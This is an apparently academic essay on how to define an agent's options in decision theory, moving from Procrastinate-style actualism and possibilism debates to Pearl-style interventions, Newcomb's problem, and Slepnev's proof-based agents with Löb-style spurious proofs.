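Koon's paper seems to have few direct replies. PhilArchive lists among its citations *Trying without fail* (2024), in which Ben Holguín and Harvey Lederman argue that anyone who tries to try to do something does try to do it. If they are right, trying is less open to failure than wading across a creek, which may encourage those who think that options are tryings. But their argument doesn't answer Koon, because the duplicate dies before she can try to try.

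### Why Twin Jane matters less than she seems to

Koon also has an explanation of why the same-mind requirement seemed attractive. He calls options *transparent* if an agent always believes she has the options she has, and never believes she has one she lacks. If options were transparent, mental duplicates would have to share them. Suppose Jane had an option that Twin Jane lacked. Since they have the same beliefs, either both believe they have it, in which case Twin Jane is wrong, or neither does, in which case Jane has an option she doesn't believe she has.

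He argues that transparency is what we really want when we think about the creek. If Twin Jane is mistakenly confident that she can cross, a theory that tells her to go upstream won't guide her. It will also mispredict her behaviour, since she will try to wade across. All of this would be true even if Jane had never existed, so the trouble comes from Twin Jane's false belief and not from the difference between the two hikers.

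But options can't be transparent if they depend on abilities, because anyone can be wrong about what they will be able to do in the next few seconds. Hedden could still say that people are wrong about their decisions less often than about their actions, which would be a reason to treat decisions as the options. Koon accepts this for ambitious acts, such as fording a creek or walking to Damascus, but doubts it for simple movements. The example of the smoker supports his doubt, because she may know that she can put down the cigarette in her hand but be wrong about whether she can decide to give up smoking.

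Some mistakes about ability are also the agent's fault. Someone might miss her best option because she ignored obvious evidence that she had it. Koon would distinguish what she ought to do given her beliefs from what she ought to do given her evidence, and criticise her for not doing the latter. Hedden prefers to say that she is at fault for what she believes, and that her choice made sense given those beliefs.

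### Koon's movement-based account

Koon proposes that options are exhaustive combinations of atomic movements. An atomic movement specifies exactly what the agent does, over a short interval, with one of the smallest physical units she consciously controls, usually a single muscle or a mental faculty. An exhaustive combination includes one atomic movement for every unit she controls.

Suppose the robot at the door controls only a wheel, which can turn forwards, turn backwards or stay still, and an arm, which can go up, go down or stay still. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. If the battery doesn't have enough power to turn the wheel forwards and raise the arm at the same time, eight options are left. For this reason, Koon applies the ability requirement twice, first to the separate movements and then to the combinations.

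No two of these options can be performed together, and there is only one way to draw up the list. Koon cares about this because overlapping options can produce contradictory advice. If the worst option were to do A and the best were to do both A and B, the agent ought not to do A and also ought to do it. The agent's limits determine how finely to divide the movements. If people can't choose to move a hand six micrometres rather than seven, those aren't separate options. The agent gets a new set of options as soon as she can change any part of what she is doing.

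The lists are enormous. Someone who could put each of twenty muscles into five positions would have 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Koon accepts this, and argues that Hedden's lists would be just as long, since a person can also decide on each of those combinations. He considers shortening the list by merging options with the same expected utility, but rejects the idea because volunteering at a dog pound and working overtime to pay for the dogs' care are different things to do, even if they might save the same number of dogs.

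The account handles Jane fairly well. Her list now includes stepping into the water in a particular way instead of "ford the creek", and the value of that step depends on what she thinks will happen next. But the problem with "ford the creek" recurs with smaller movements. If she thinks her leg may cramp, the score for lifting it in exactly this way ignores that possibility, because it is calculated as if the leg goes up. Koon's point that no account can make options transparent is a good reason to expect such doubts, but it doesn't provide a way to take them into account. An exact list of muscle movements also raises the marksman's difficulty of choosing between postures he can't describe.

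### Doubts about deciding

Treating decisions rather than acts as the options doesn't remove this difficulty either. Schwarz points out that decisions need suitable descriptions just as acts do. The walker doesn't know that her decision to try a berry is also a decision that will cause her to eat a blueberry. She may also be uncertain what she has decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide it. Schwarz thinks the mere possibility of Frankfurt's cases disproves Hedden's claim that the mind determines which decisions are available.

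Schwarz still thinks the view that options are decisions is on the right track. His primitive labels stand for control states, the internal states that start each act. An agent can be wrong about what will follow from choosing a label without being wrong about which labels there are. If the robot's wheel seizes, the label for the forward command stays on its list, and the robot may learn to expect no effect from choosing it.

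A demon can still prevent the control state. Suppose someone has good reason to turn left at a fork, but a demon will strike her down if she is about to decide to do so. Her only available decision is to turn right. But if she is rational, we should predict that the demon will strike her down, not that she will turn right, so an accurate model of her seems to need turning left as an option. Schwarz also imagines a demon that swaps her decisions, causing her to decide to turn right whenever she is about to decide to turn left, and vice versa. The better her reasons for turning left, the more likely she is to choose the option with the lower expected utility.

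He responds by restricting decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, meaning that they can bring about every control state on their list. This keeps the ability requirement but excludes many agents. The man with the guardian angel can't decide to jump into the woodchipper, so if that decision is on his list, the theory doesn't apply even to his decisions about lottery tickets. It also doesn't apply to anyone whom lightning is about to kill. The restriction limits the theory's use in criticizing agents more than its use in guiding them. Jane can't check whether lightning is about to strike, but she loses nothing by reasoning as if it weren't, since if it does strike she won't be deciding anything.

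Schwarz is more worried about agents who only *suspect* a demon. Suppose Jane is now sure that she would get across if she decided to, but has credence 0.5 that a demon would strike her down just before she made the decision, an outcome with utility −100. "Decide to ford the creek" scores 10, because if she makes the decision, the demon hasn't stopped her. The score leaves out the danger, just as it left out falling in at the start. This can happen even if there is no demon and she has full control, so Schwarz thinks he may have to exclude these cases as well.

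Pollock had raised this kind of objection in 2002, arguing that an agent may be unable even to try. He proposed that we evaluate *conditional policies* instead of ordinary actions. Jane's policy would be to try to ford the creek if she can try, and otherwise to do nothing. As Mullen sets out the calculation, its value is

P(C) · EU(B and C) + P(not C) · EU(nothing and not C)

where B is trying to ford and C is being able to try. If doing nothing because she can't try means that the demon has struck, this comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and she should stay away from the creek.

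Mullen agrees with that result but finds a problem when Jane suspects a second demon, which might strike if she were about to decide to go home. Pollock's policy for going home includes the value of doing nothing when she can't try to go home. In some of those cases, she does nothing because she was about to ford the creek and the first demon struck her down. A danger she would face only by choosing the creek therefore lowers the value of going home.

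Mullen instead proposes that Jane's option is the conditional "if Jane were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it". This can be true even when a demon stops her from deciding, so its value can include the harm the demon does. Mullen accepts two strange consequences, that the option isn't an action and that Jane can't be certain of making it true.

These accounts disagree partly because each tries to use one list of options for two purposes. Koon's list contains what an agent can really do, so it may imply that Twin Jane should go upstream even when she is confident that she can ford the creek. Mullen's list contains what she takes herself to be choosing between, which explains why she wades in, but it can include decisions that she is unable to make. Hedden wanted a single list to serve both purposes, but Koon's argument gives us convincing reason to think that none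 can. Schwarz comes closest by leaving out the agents for whom the two lists differ. To cover those agents too, it seems better to keep both lists, using the agent's own list to work out what she will select and the list of her real abilities to work out whether she can do it.

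## Deciding whether later acts count as present options

If the robot at the door decides to ring the bell, its arm takes a second or two to reach the button, but the robot has no further decisions to make. Ringing can therefore be an option even though it takes time. A plan is less clearly an option when carrying it out depends on choices the agent has yet to make, because the agent can't make those choices now and may make them badly later.

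The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) made famous. An editor invites him to review a book. In the version in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019), he is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review, which is the worst outcome.

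Suppose accepting and writing has a utility of 10, accepting and not writing has −10, and declining has 0. Procrastinate's credence that he would write the review if he accepted is 0.1. Accepting then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so he should decline. But he is able to accept and then write, which has a utility of 10. If "accept and write" is one of his present options, he should choose it, and that requires accepting.

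Philosophers usually discuss the example as a question about moral obligation and assume there is a definite fact about what he would do if he accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) says that the debate doesn't depend on this assumption, so we can use a credence of 0.1 instead.

### Two senses of being able to carry out a plan

Holly Smith, who published an earlier version of the example in 1978, defined two kinds of ability to do something later. In the weaker sense, you are able to do it if you can take the first step now, will be able to take the second once you have taken the first, and so on to the end. In the stronger sense, you are able to do it only if you would do it later if you wanted to now.

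Procrastinate can write the review in the weaker sense, because he can accept today and nothing will prevent him from writing afterwards. He can't in the stronger sense if today's enthusiasm will have worn off by the time he sits down to work. Smith at first used the weaker sense to identify an agent's options, but later rejected it for this purpose because agents "could not make practical use of" advice to follow a course they would abandon no matter what they wanted now.

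The two sides can agree about which abilities Procrastinate has in each sense. They disagree about which of these abilities give him options.

### What each rule puts on the list

*Possibilism* counts as an option every course that he could complete over time. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* explains this "could" in terms of schedules of intentions. He could write the review if forming intentions on some available schedule, starting now, would lead him to write it. Intending to accept today and intending to write next month is such a schedule. His best option is therefore "accept and write". He ought to accept because accepting is part of that option, and his credence of 0.1 does not affect this.

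*Actualism* evaluates what he can do now by what he would in fact do afterwards. Accepting is worth −8 and declining 0, so he ought to decline. Jackson and Pargetter treat this rule for evaluating options as separate from the choice of an option set, in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009). They use different sets for different questions. He ought to decline if the set contains only accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if it contains whole courses of action.

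He can't do both, but they argue that he could still do everything he ought. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation. His reason to decline is that he wouldn't write the review if he accepted, and if he did accept and write it, that would be false and the reason would disappear. Hedden points out that this doesn't work when what someone ought to do depends on what he believes, because writing the review next month can't change his credence of 0.1 today. Smith's 1976 version of actualism avoids the conflict by comparing the immediate acts first, and then considering only what can follow the best of them. On that version, he ought just to decline.

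Douglas Portmore defends *securitism*, which counts as options only the courses of action that some present intention would secure. Its appeal is clearest when the acts happen at the same time. *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control* gives the example of Dr. Singh, who has two drugs, one for each hand. Giving both would cure her patient, giving either one alone would kill him, and giving neither would leave him with a painful, incurable condition. She is his jilted lover and is about to give him drug A alone. Portmore argues that she ought to give him both. If we hold fixed that she won't give him drug B, she ought to withhold A as well, but he thinks we shouldn't hold that fixed, because she has just as much control over B as over A.

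Securitism treats later acts in the same way, with two qualifications. First, the intention need not describe the whole course of action. A student may be able to secure a PhD by intending to start one, even though she can't yet intend to write about ideas she hasn't studied. Second, the attitudes that accompany the intention must be permissible. If someone would eat a healthy dinner tonight only if he irrationally believed that his life depended on it, then eating one is not among his options this afternoon.

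We can't tell what securitism implies for Procrastinate without knowing why his chance of writing is 0.1. It might be that he would certainly write if he accepted with a firm resolve to finish, but there is only one chance in ten that he would accept with that resolve. Then "accept and write" is one of his options. Or his chance of writing might be 0.1 however firmly he resolves today. Then he can secure only declining, worth 0, or accepting and deliberately not writing, worth −10, so he ought to decline.

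Hedden counts only present decisions as options. Procrastinate can decide to decline (worth 0), to accept while leaving the writing open (worth −8), or to accept and not write (worth −10). On Bratman's view of decisions, Procrastinate can't decide to accept and write if he believes he wouldn't carry it out. Even if he could make that decision, it would score badly because he expects not to follow through. If he believes he would follow through, the decision is available and is worth 10.

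| Rule | Resolve would work, and he knows it | Resolve would work, but he believes it wouldn't | Resolve would make no difference, and he knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Actualism (Smith's 1976 version) | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Accept | Accept, if he is capable of correcting his belief | Decline |
| Hedden's present decisions | Accept | Decline | Decline |

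Under actualism, he should decline even when he knows a firm resolve would work, because what matters is what would happen if he accepted, and he would probably accept half-heartedly. In a similar example from Portmore (2016), *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, it would be best to open a bag of cookies and eat just one, but if you opened it you would eat them all and be sick. Portmore argues that we should evaluate only the most detailed options directly. If "open the bag and eat one" is the best of these, then opening the bag is permissible because it is part of that option.

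### When the recommended course ends in disaster

Suppose the value of accepting and not writing falls from −10 to −1,000. Accepting is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −899, but possibilism still implies that Procrastinate should accept, and would imply this however bad the likely result. In a non-moral case from Christopher Woodard, Smith is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy one.

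Possibilists reply by distinguishing two kinds of obligation. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write. He also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write if he accepts. Possibilists also accept that a friend ought to advise him to decline. Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child's turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though that is what he ought to do.

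This may be a good defence of possibilism as a theory of obligation, but it doesn't help Procrastinate choose. Like his friend, he has a credence of 0.1 that he will write. He can expect the worst outcome if he acts on the unconditional obligation, and acting on the conditional one means using his prediction about himself after all.

Possibilism also undervalues precautions. Suppose Procrastinate could accept and ask a colleague to pester him every week. This would raise his chance of writing to 0.8, but the embarrassment would subtract 1 from the value of the outcome. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) − 1 = 5, the highest available to him. But a possibilist who ranks completed courses gives "accept, be pestered and write" 9 and "accept and write" 10, so asking the colleague seems only to lose a point. *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* (White 2020) argues that imperfect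 agents have a responsibility to manage themselves, which seems to require taking account of the ways they are likely to go wrong. A rule that ignores these likely failures gives them no reason to take precautions.

### Being let off because of one's own faults

Actualism seems to excuse Procrastinate from reviewing the book merely because he is the sort of person who wouldn't do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more disturbing case. A murderer could kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will choose to kill ten people tomorrow, whereas if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody else. Actualism therefore implies that he ought to kill someone today.

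Jackson and Pargetter can say that he also ought to kill nobody on either day, and that he violates this obligation if he kills the one. Smith's 1976 version doesn't allow this claim. Its defenders reply that ignoring what he would do tomorrow also has a bad result, in this case nine more deaths.

Hedden faces a milder version of the objection and answers that Procrastinate can be criticised on other grounds. Weakness of will may itself be irrational. If Procrastinate has overcome it but still believes he is weak-willed, he may be to blame for the belief because of his past conduct, or he may have had no good evidence for it. If he had good but misleading evidence and did nothing irrational to produce it, Hedden thinks Procrastinate deserves no criticism for declining.

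I would be less generous to the murderer, since his fault is a choice he will make tomorrow with full control. Timmerman and Yishai Cohen separate a moral "ought" from a practical one. The practical "ought" takes a person's shortcomings into account, so in this sense she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to stop herself doing something worse later. This distinction seems sensible, because an option set that helps someone limit the damage doesn't also have to determine whether he is to blame for it.

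### Finding out what an intention would secure

Securitism excuses fewer people, because it ignores bad conduct that a present intention would prevent. If resolving today to kill nobody would work, the murderer ought to do that. But the rule depends on a fact about what his resolve would lead to, and there may be no such fact. Procrastinate's colleague raises his chance of writing the review to 0.8. It is unclear whether that secures the review, and any cut-off between 0.8 and certainty would be arbitrary.

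A securitist can reply by replacing "would" with probabilities. Portmore does this when he states actualism, because there may be no fact about what a gambler who didn't roll the dice would have rolled. We could then list the intentions Procrastinate can form today and weight the results of each by their chances. Accepting with the colleague's help is worth 5, and we don't have to decide whether it secures anything. But this brings securitism close to Hedden's rule. The main remaining difference is whether we use the real chances or the agent's estimates of them, and an agent can only calculate with estimates.

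Some critics think securitism is still too lenient. *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) classes it as a kind of actualism, and securitism does excuse people whose vices are too strong for any present intention to overcome. Its verdicts can also change over time. In a case based on one by Jacob Ross, Sally is a good person whom kidnappers will corrupt. Nothing she intends now would stop her from killing someone in five years, but she can ensure that she kills one person and not two. When the day comes, she will be able to kill nobody. Securitism implies now that she ought to kill one person then, but on the day it will imply that she ought to kill nobody.

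Securitists can answer that Sally should treat the part of her future she can't now control as she would treat someone else's behaviour. That makes sense of the change, because an agent's options depend on the time. Sally can't choose today to spare everyone, but she will be able to on the day.

### An agent that has to predict itself

A possibilist agent needs to know only what it will be able to do later. Under the other rules, an agent has to predict what it will do after each act, intention or decision it is considering. Some philosophers think such predictions are improper. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) contrasts predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. It traces to Kant the idea that mixing these two standpoints is a sign of bad faith, but argues that the idea now causes more confusion than clarity.

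An agent can't treat all of its own acts as settled. Sergio Tenenbaum, quoted in *Deliberative Openness and the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2015), says that an adviser can take for granted what someone will do in a way that the person can't while deliberating. The post agrees about the person's present choice but not about later ones. This seems right. If Procrastinate treated it as settled that he will decline, he would have nothing left to decide. An agent that proves its present action in advance also runs into other problems. But Procrastinate can treat his idleness next month as a fact about the world, like the date of the deadline.

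To predict a later choice, the agent has to work out which options it will have then and how it will rank them. Those rankings may depend on choices later still. If the series of choices ends, the agent can start with the last one and work backwards. Procrastinate would first predict what he will do at his desk next month, with the book unread and something more amusing to do, and then decide how to answer the editor's invitation.

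Seeing a prediction may also change the act it predicts. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent, Bob, who rebels against any prediction he sees by doing whatever is given a probability below 0.5. A machine that predicts Bob with 99% accuracy when he can't see its output can't stay that accurate once he sees it. Suppose Procrastinate is like Bob: he writes out of shame if he reads a forecast below 0.5, and becomes complacent and doesn't write if he reads one of 0.5 or more. No forecast he reads will be correct. Accepting is worth more than declining only if his chance of writing is above 0.5, so he can't use any of these forecasts to decide. Most agents are less contrary, but they still need a forecast that remains accurate after they have read it.

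An overly pessimistic forecast can also last indefinitely. If Procrastinate's true chance of writing were 0.9, accepting would be worth 8. But as long as he believes it is 0.1, he will decline every invitation and never get the evidence that would correct him.

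## Working out what would follow from an option the agent will not take

Procrastinate never learns what would have happened if he had accepted an invitation, because he declines them all. The robot at the door has the same problem with two of its three options. It gave waiting a value of 2 and pushing a value of 1.6, then rang the bell, so it will never learn whether either value was accurate. It still needs a method for estimating them, and the quality of its choice depends on that method.

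One method uses the robot's credence in each outcome given that it performs the act, as in Jeffrey's formula. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this fails for a deterministic agent with an accurate enough description of itself. Such an agent assigns probability zero to any act it won't perform, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

### Setting the action by hand

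The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known alternative. It starts from a causal graph, which has a variable for each relevant fact and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. To find out what would follow from an act, we:

1. find the variable that stands for the act;
2. delete all the arrows leading into it;
3. set it to the act by hand and work out the effects along the remaining arrows.

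Pearl calls this an intervention. Suppose the robot's clock has failed, and its credence that today is a workday is 0.5. Someone is in with probability 0.8 on workdays and 1 on other days, which gives the overall probability of 0.9 we have used so far. Suppose also that a timer lets the robot ring only on workdays. Learning that it rings would then show that today is a workday, which lowers the value of ringing from 8 to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7. But ringing the bell doesn't cause today to be a workday. If we delete the arrow from the day to the act and set the act to "ring", the probability of a workday stays at 0.5 and the value of ringing stays at 8.

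An intervention overrides whatever would normally produce the act, so it can be used to work out what would follow even from acts the agent is certain not to perform. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) describes conditionals based on interventions as the dominant paradigm in formal causal reasoning in AI. It offers an alternative based on David Lewis's theory, which judges a conditional by what happens in the possible situations most similar to the real one. The paper proves that one can define "actual cause" this way, without interventions.

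In Pearl's method, whoever draws the graph decides which values the act variable can take, so the method doesn't supply the option set. It also leaves open which variable stands for the choice, as Anna Salamon pointed out in a follow-up to her discussion of could/would/should algorithms. Her example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

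| Variable set by hand | Effect on the prediction | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's physical act | None, since the prediction came earlier | Take both boxes |
| The circuitry that produces the act | The predictor scanned the circuitry, so the prediction changes with it | Take only the opaque box |
| The result of the computation that the circuitry carries out | The predictor worked out the same result, so the prediction changes with it | Take only the opaque box |

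The last two rows lead to different choices when a second machine runs the same computation and neither machine can examine the other. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Intervening on one program's act or circuitry does not change what the other program does. If the other cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so the program defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. Intervening on the result of the shared computation changes both acts at once, so the payoff is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and both programs cooperate.

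Soares and Fallenstein prefer the result of the computation, but they don't think anyone knows how to draw the graph. A detailed enough description of a machine contains transistors but no variable called "the act". If we combine the transistors into one variable, we may leave out something that matters, such as that some acts take more computation and may overheat the machine. A graph of computations is harder still, because the modeller has to recognise when two physical systems run the same algorithm, even if their programs are in different languages. The graph may also have to represent an opponent who does the same as the agent only 80% of the time.

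### Slepnev's two programs

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev uses two deterministic programs instead of a graph. The program agent() returns a whole number that encodes an action, and world() calls agent() and returns a utility. agent() has access to the source code of both, so it has nothing to observe or estimate and is uncertain only about what it hasn't yet worked out. The problem is to write an agent() that makes world() return as high a utility as possible, without knowing in advance which world() will call it.

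Newcomb's problem looks like this, with 2 standing for taking both boxes:

```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    extra  = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The line for the opaque box is the predictor, which runs the agent's program to see what it will do. The next line is the agent's actual choice. Slepnev's agent() then works as follows:

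1. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed length and collects theorems of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U".
2. It finds the theorem with the highest U.
3. It returns the A from that theorem.

The agent quickly proves that if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000, and that if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000. Both statements follow from the code of world() alone. So the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

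The "if" in these theorems is the one used in elementary logic, where "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Since agent() returns 1, "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000" is true because its first half is false. But "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000" is true for the same reason, and if the agent had proved that, it would have taken both boxes.

Slepnev argues that it can't have. Suppose it did prove that returning 2 leads to 1,000 and also that it leads to 5,000,000. Since world() can't return two different numbers, it follows that agent() doesn't return 2. From there the agent can prove that returning 2 leads to any utility whatever, including ones far above a million. So it would return 2, having proved that it doesn't, and the ordinary axioms of arithmetic would have led to a false result about a program's output. As long as those axioms are sound, the agent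 finds only one value for each output. (The length limit also has to leave room for the extra steps.)

The agent can't use this argument to work out in advance that it will return 1. The argument assumes that the proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So both outputs look possible to the agent during its search, even though it has its own source code and one of the outputs is impossible. Slepnev agreed with a commenter that this can be seen as a formal version of Yudkowsky's account of "could". It adds to that account the method of reasoning from a false supposition that Salamon was asking for.

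The model requires that world() depend on nothing about the agent except the number it returns, as Slepnev stated in reply to a reader's question. If world() could also depend on the agent's source code or running time, then for any design there could be a world that penalised it, so no design would do well in every world.

A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev shows what can happen when this condition fails. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that her opponent, the agent, is a powerful predictor writes 9, expecting it to predict this and write 1. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1, the best reply. It has evaluated its options correctly, but she wrote 9 only because she knew how it would evaluate them.

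### What the agent can find out about its own options

A reader also asked what the proof search adds to a simpler method, in which the agent replaces every call to agent() in the code with 1 and runs the result, does the same with 2, and chooses whichever number gives the better result. Slepnev conceded that it adds little. The main difference is that the proof search can also detect when a different program in world() provably returns the same output as agent().

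Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) is about that difference. An ordinary control problem has a control variable, such as a thermostat's setting, and a formula for how the result depends on it. But world() is a constant program, which means that it takes no inputs and its code fixes its output. We can't rely on the calls to agent() as control variables, because we could replace each call with the agent's code, and then nothing in world() would be marked as the agent's.

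Nesov's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs agent2(), a program that returns the same number as agent() but may look nothing like it. If the modeller treats only the call to agent() as the control variable, the prediction stays fixed and the agent takes both boxes, as in the first row of Salamon's table. Nesov concludes that the problem shouldn't specify what depends on the agent, and that the agent should work this out by proving that agent2() = agent() and then deriving what follows from each possible value. The agent's one advantage is that it can make statements such as "agent() = 1" true by returning 1. Each such statement may imply others about the rest of the program, so the agent can control parts of world() that nobody has labelled as depending on it.

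To see how much of its option set an agent could discover this way, suppose the robot runs Slepnev's program. The program's world() contains a complete simulation of the doorstep, in which the door is shut, someone is home, the wheel has seized, and nobody has told the robot about the bell.

| Output | What world() does with it | What the robot can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The utility is 2 |
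| 1 | Raises the arm to the bell, and someone answers | The utility is 9 |
| 2 | Powers the wheel, which does not turn | The utility is 2 |
| 3 | Nothing, since no wire is connected | The utility is 2 |

The robot learns that output 1 is worth 9, and in that sense it discovers the bell. It has no false entry for pushing forward, because output 2 stands for powering the wheel, which the robot can prove achieves nothing. "Walk through the wall" doesn't come up, because no output produces it. The robot could also find that outputs 0, 2 and 3 are interchangeable. These are considerable advantages over a list that an engineer types in.

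But Slepnev builds into agent() both that the robot has an output and that the output is a whole number, so the robot doesn't discover either fact. The limit on proof length also restricts how many numbers the search can cover. Nesov's example assumes that the agent returns only 1 or 2, and Soares and Fallenstein give their algorithm a finite set of actions. So the agent starts with a set of labels and works out what would follow from each. These labels resemble the ones Schwarz proposed for the marksman, which identify a control state without describing the act. The robot also needs the complete source code of its world, which no real robot has.

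### A choice between five and ten

Slepnev's agent goes through every proof up to its limit before it chooses. An agent that acts on the first satisfactory proof it finds is easier to mislead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a very simple world to show this: world() returns 5 if the agent takes a $5 bill and 10 if it takes a $10 bill. The agent looks for a proof of what each choice leads to and takes the better one. Let P be the sentence:

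*If the agent takes 5, then world() = 5, and if the agent takes 10, then world() = 0.*

The second half looks false, and any reader of the code would expect the agent to take 10. But consider what follows if the agent finds a proof of P:

1. It compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
2. world() returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take 10, so the second half of P is true as well, in the logician's sense of "if".
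4. So if the agent finds a proof of P, then P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can reproduce them. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P".
6. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, the system can then prove P itself.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes 5.

*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, though it is valid. The agent takes 5 because it has proved that taking 10 is worth little, and that claim is true only because the agent takes 5.

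Löb's theorem (1955) applies to any formal system that includes the basic axioms of whole-number arithmetic. Such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. One might expect it to accept the statement for every P, since the statement seems only to express trust in the system's own proofs. Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

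- Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove that L is provable, and it can also prove "if L is provable, then P", because that is what L amounts to. Putting the two together, it can prove P.
- The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
- We are assuming that it also proves "if P is provable, then P". It follows that if L is provable, then P. But this is L, so the system has now proved L.
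- Since it has proved L, it can prove that L is provable, and from this and L it can prove P.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three general conditions that, along with self-referential sentences, are enough for this argument. Most standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions, and the paper shows that this makes those logics inconsistent for agents that can reason about themselves. It presents two replacement logics that avoid the problem. Blocking Löb's theorem would remove this route to a spurious proof, but the agent would still need a way to tell what would have followed from taking 10.

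Löb's theorem can also be useful. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), programs read each other's source code before they play. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Here a self-fulfilling proof benefits both players, but FairBot only looks for a proof of cooperation and never compares the values of two acts.

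### Can an ordinary search go wrong?

The derivation has a gap at step 4. P comes true if the agent *acts on* a proof of P, but an ordinary search might first find the straightforward proof that taking 10 gives 10. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, closed the gap by giving the agent a biased assistant. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is the family of theories that these proof-searching agents were meant to formalise.)

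In this example, world() returns 5 if the agent returns 1, and 10 otherwise. The agent checks a proof it receives from an assistant. If the proof validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out the problem itself. The assistant looks only for a proof that returning 1 gives 5 and returning anything else gives at most 5. If such a proof exists, the assistant finds it, the agent returns 1, and what the proof states is true. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists. So the agent finds no mistake in the proof and gets 5 when it could have had 10. Nesov commented that the assistant differs from a normal search only in ignoring the natural proofs.

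A badly designed search might do the same thing by accident. Slepnev imagines adding a long calculation to world() before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that 10 is available then has to include the whole calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it, so it stays about as short as before. A search that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs could therefore find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly for a spurious reason, so good test results wouldn't show that the search was sound.

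Adding uncertainty doesn't help much. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent with 95% credence that it faces the choice between 5 and 10 can have the usual problem within that 95%. A commenter on Slepnev's original post suggested replacing the proofs with probabilities, but the agent can still go wrong. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. The agent might be 99% sure that if it returns 1, world() returns 1, and 99% sure that if it returns 2, world() returns 5. It therefore returns 2, and both statements are true, the first only because the agent didn't return 1. So an agent can't detect this mistake by checking whether the statements it relied on were true.

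Another suggestion is to make the agent take every action with some small probability, so that it never has to suppose an impossible action. But the agent may then judge an action by the unusual circumstances in which it would take it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes that action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset. Randomness also causes trouble in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's program runs twice. If the two runs use separate random numbers, a deviation in one gives no information about the other, and the agent takes both boxes. If they share random numbers, then as Slepnev observed, the modeller has in effect told the agent where its copies are.

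### Doing whatever one has proved one won't do

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which Slepnev based on joint work with Nesov, has a stranger remedy. The agent uses a formal system S and follows three rules in order:

1. If S proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that S proves would result from it. If some action has none, give up.
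3. Take the action with the highest utility.

Slepnev calls the opening rule "playing chicken with the universe". Like Bob, the agent rebels against predictions, but only those proved in S. If S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it can never prove that the agent won't take a given action, because the agent would then take that action and the theorem would be false.

This is enough to protect the agent in the choice between 5 and 10. S proves from the code of world() that taking 10 gives 10. If S also proved that taking 10 gives 0, it could prove that the agent doesn't take 10. The agent would then take 10, and S would have proved something false. A sound system therefore never proves that taking 10 gives 0. The earlier derivation of P now fails at its first step, because an agent with a proof of P would take 10.

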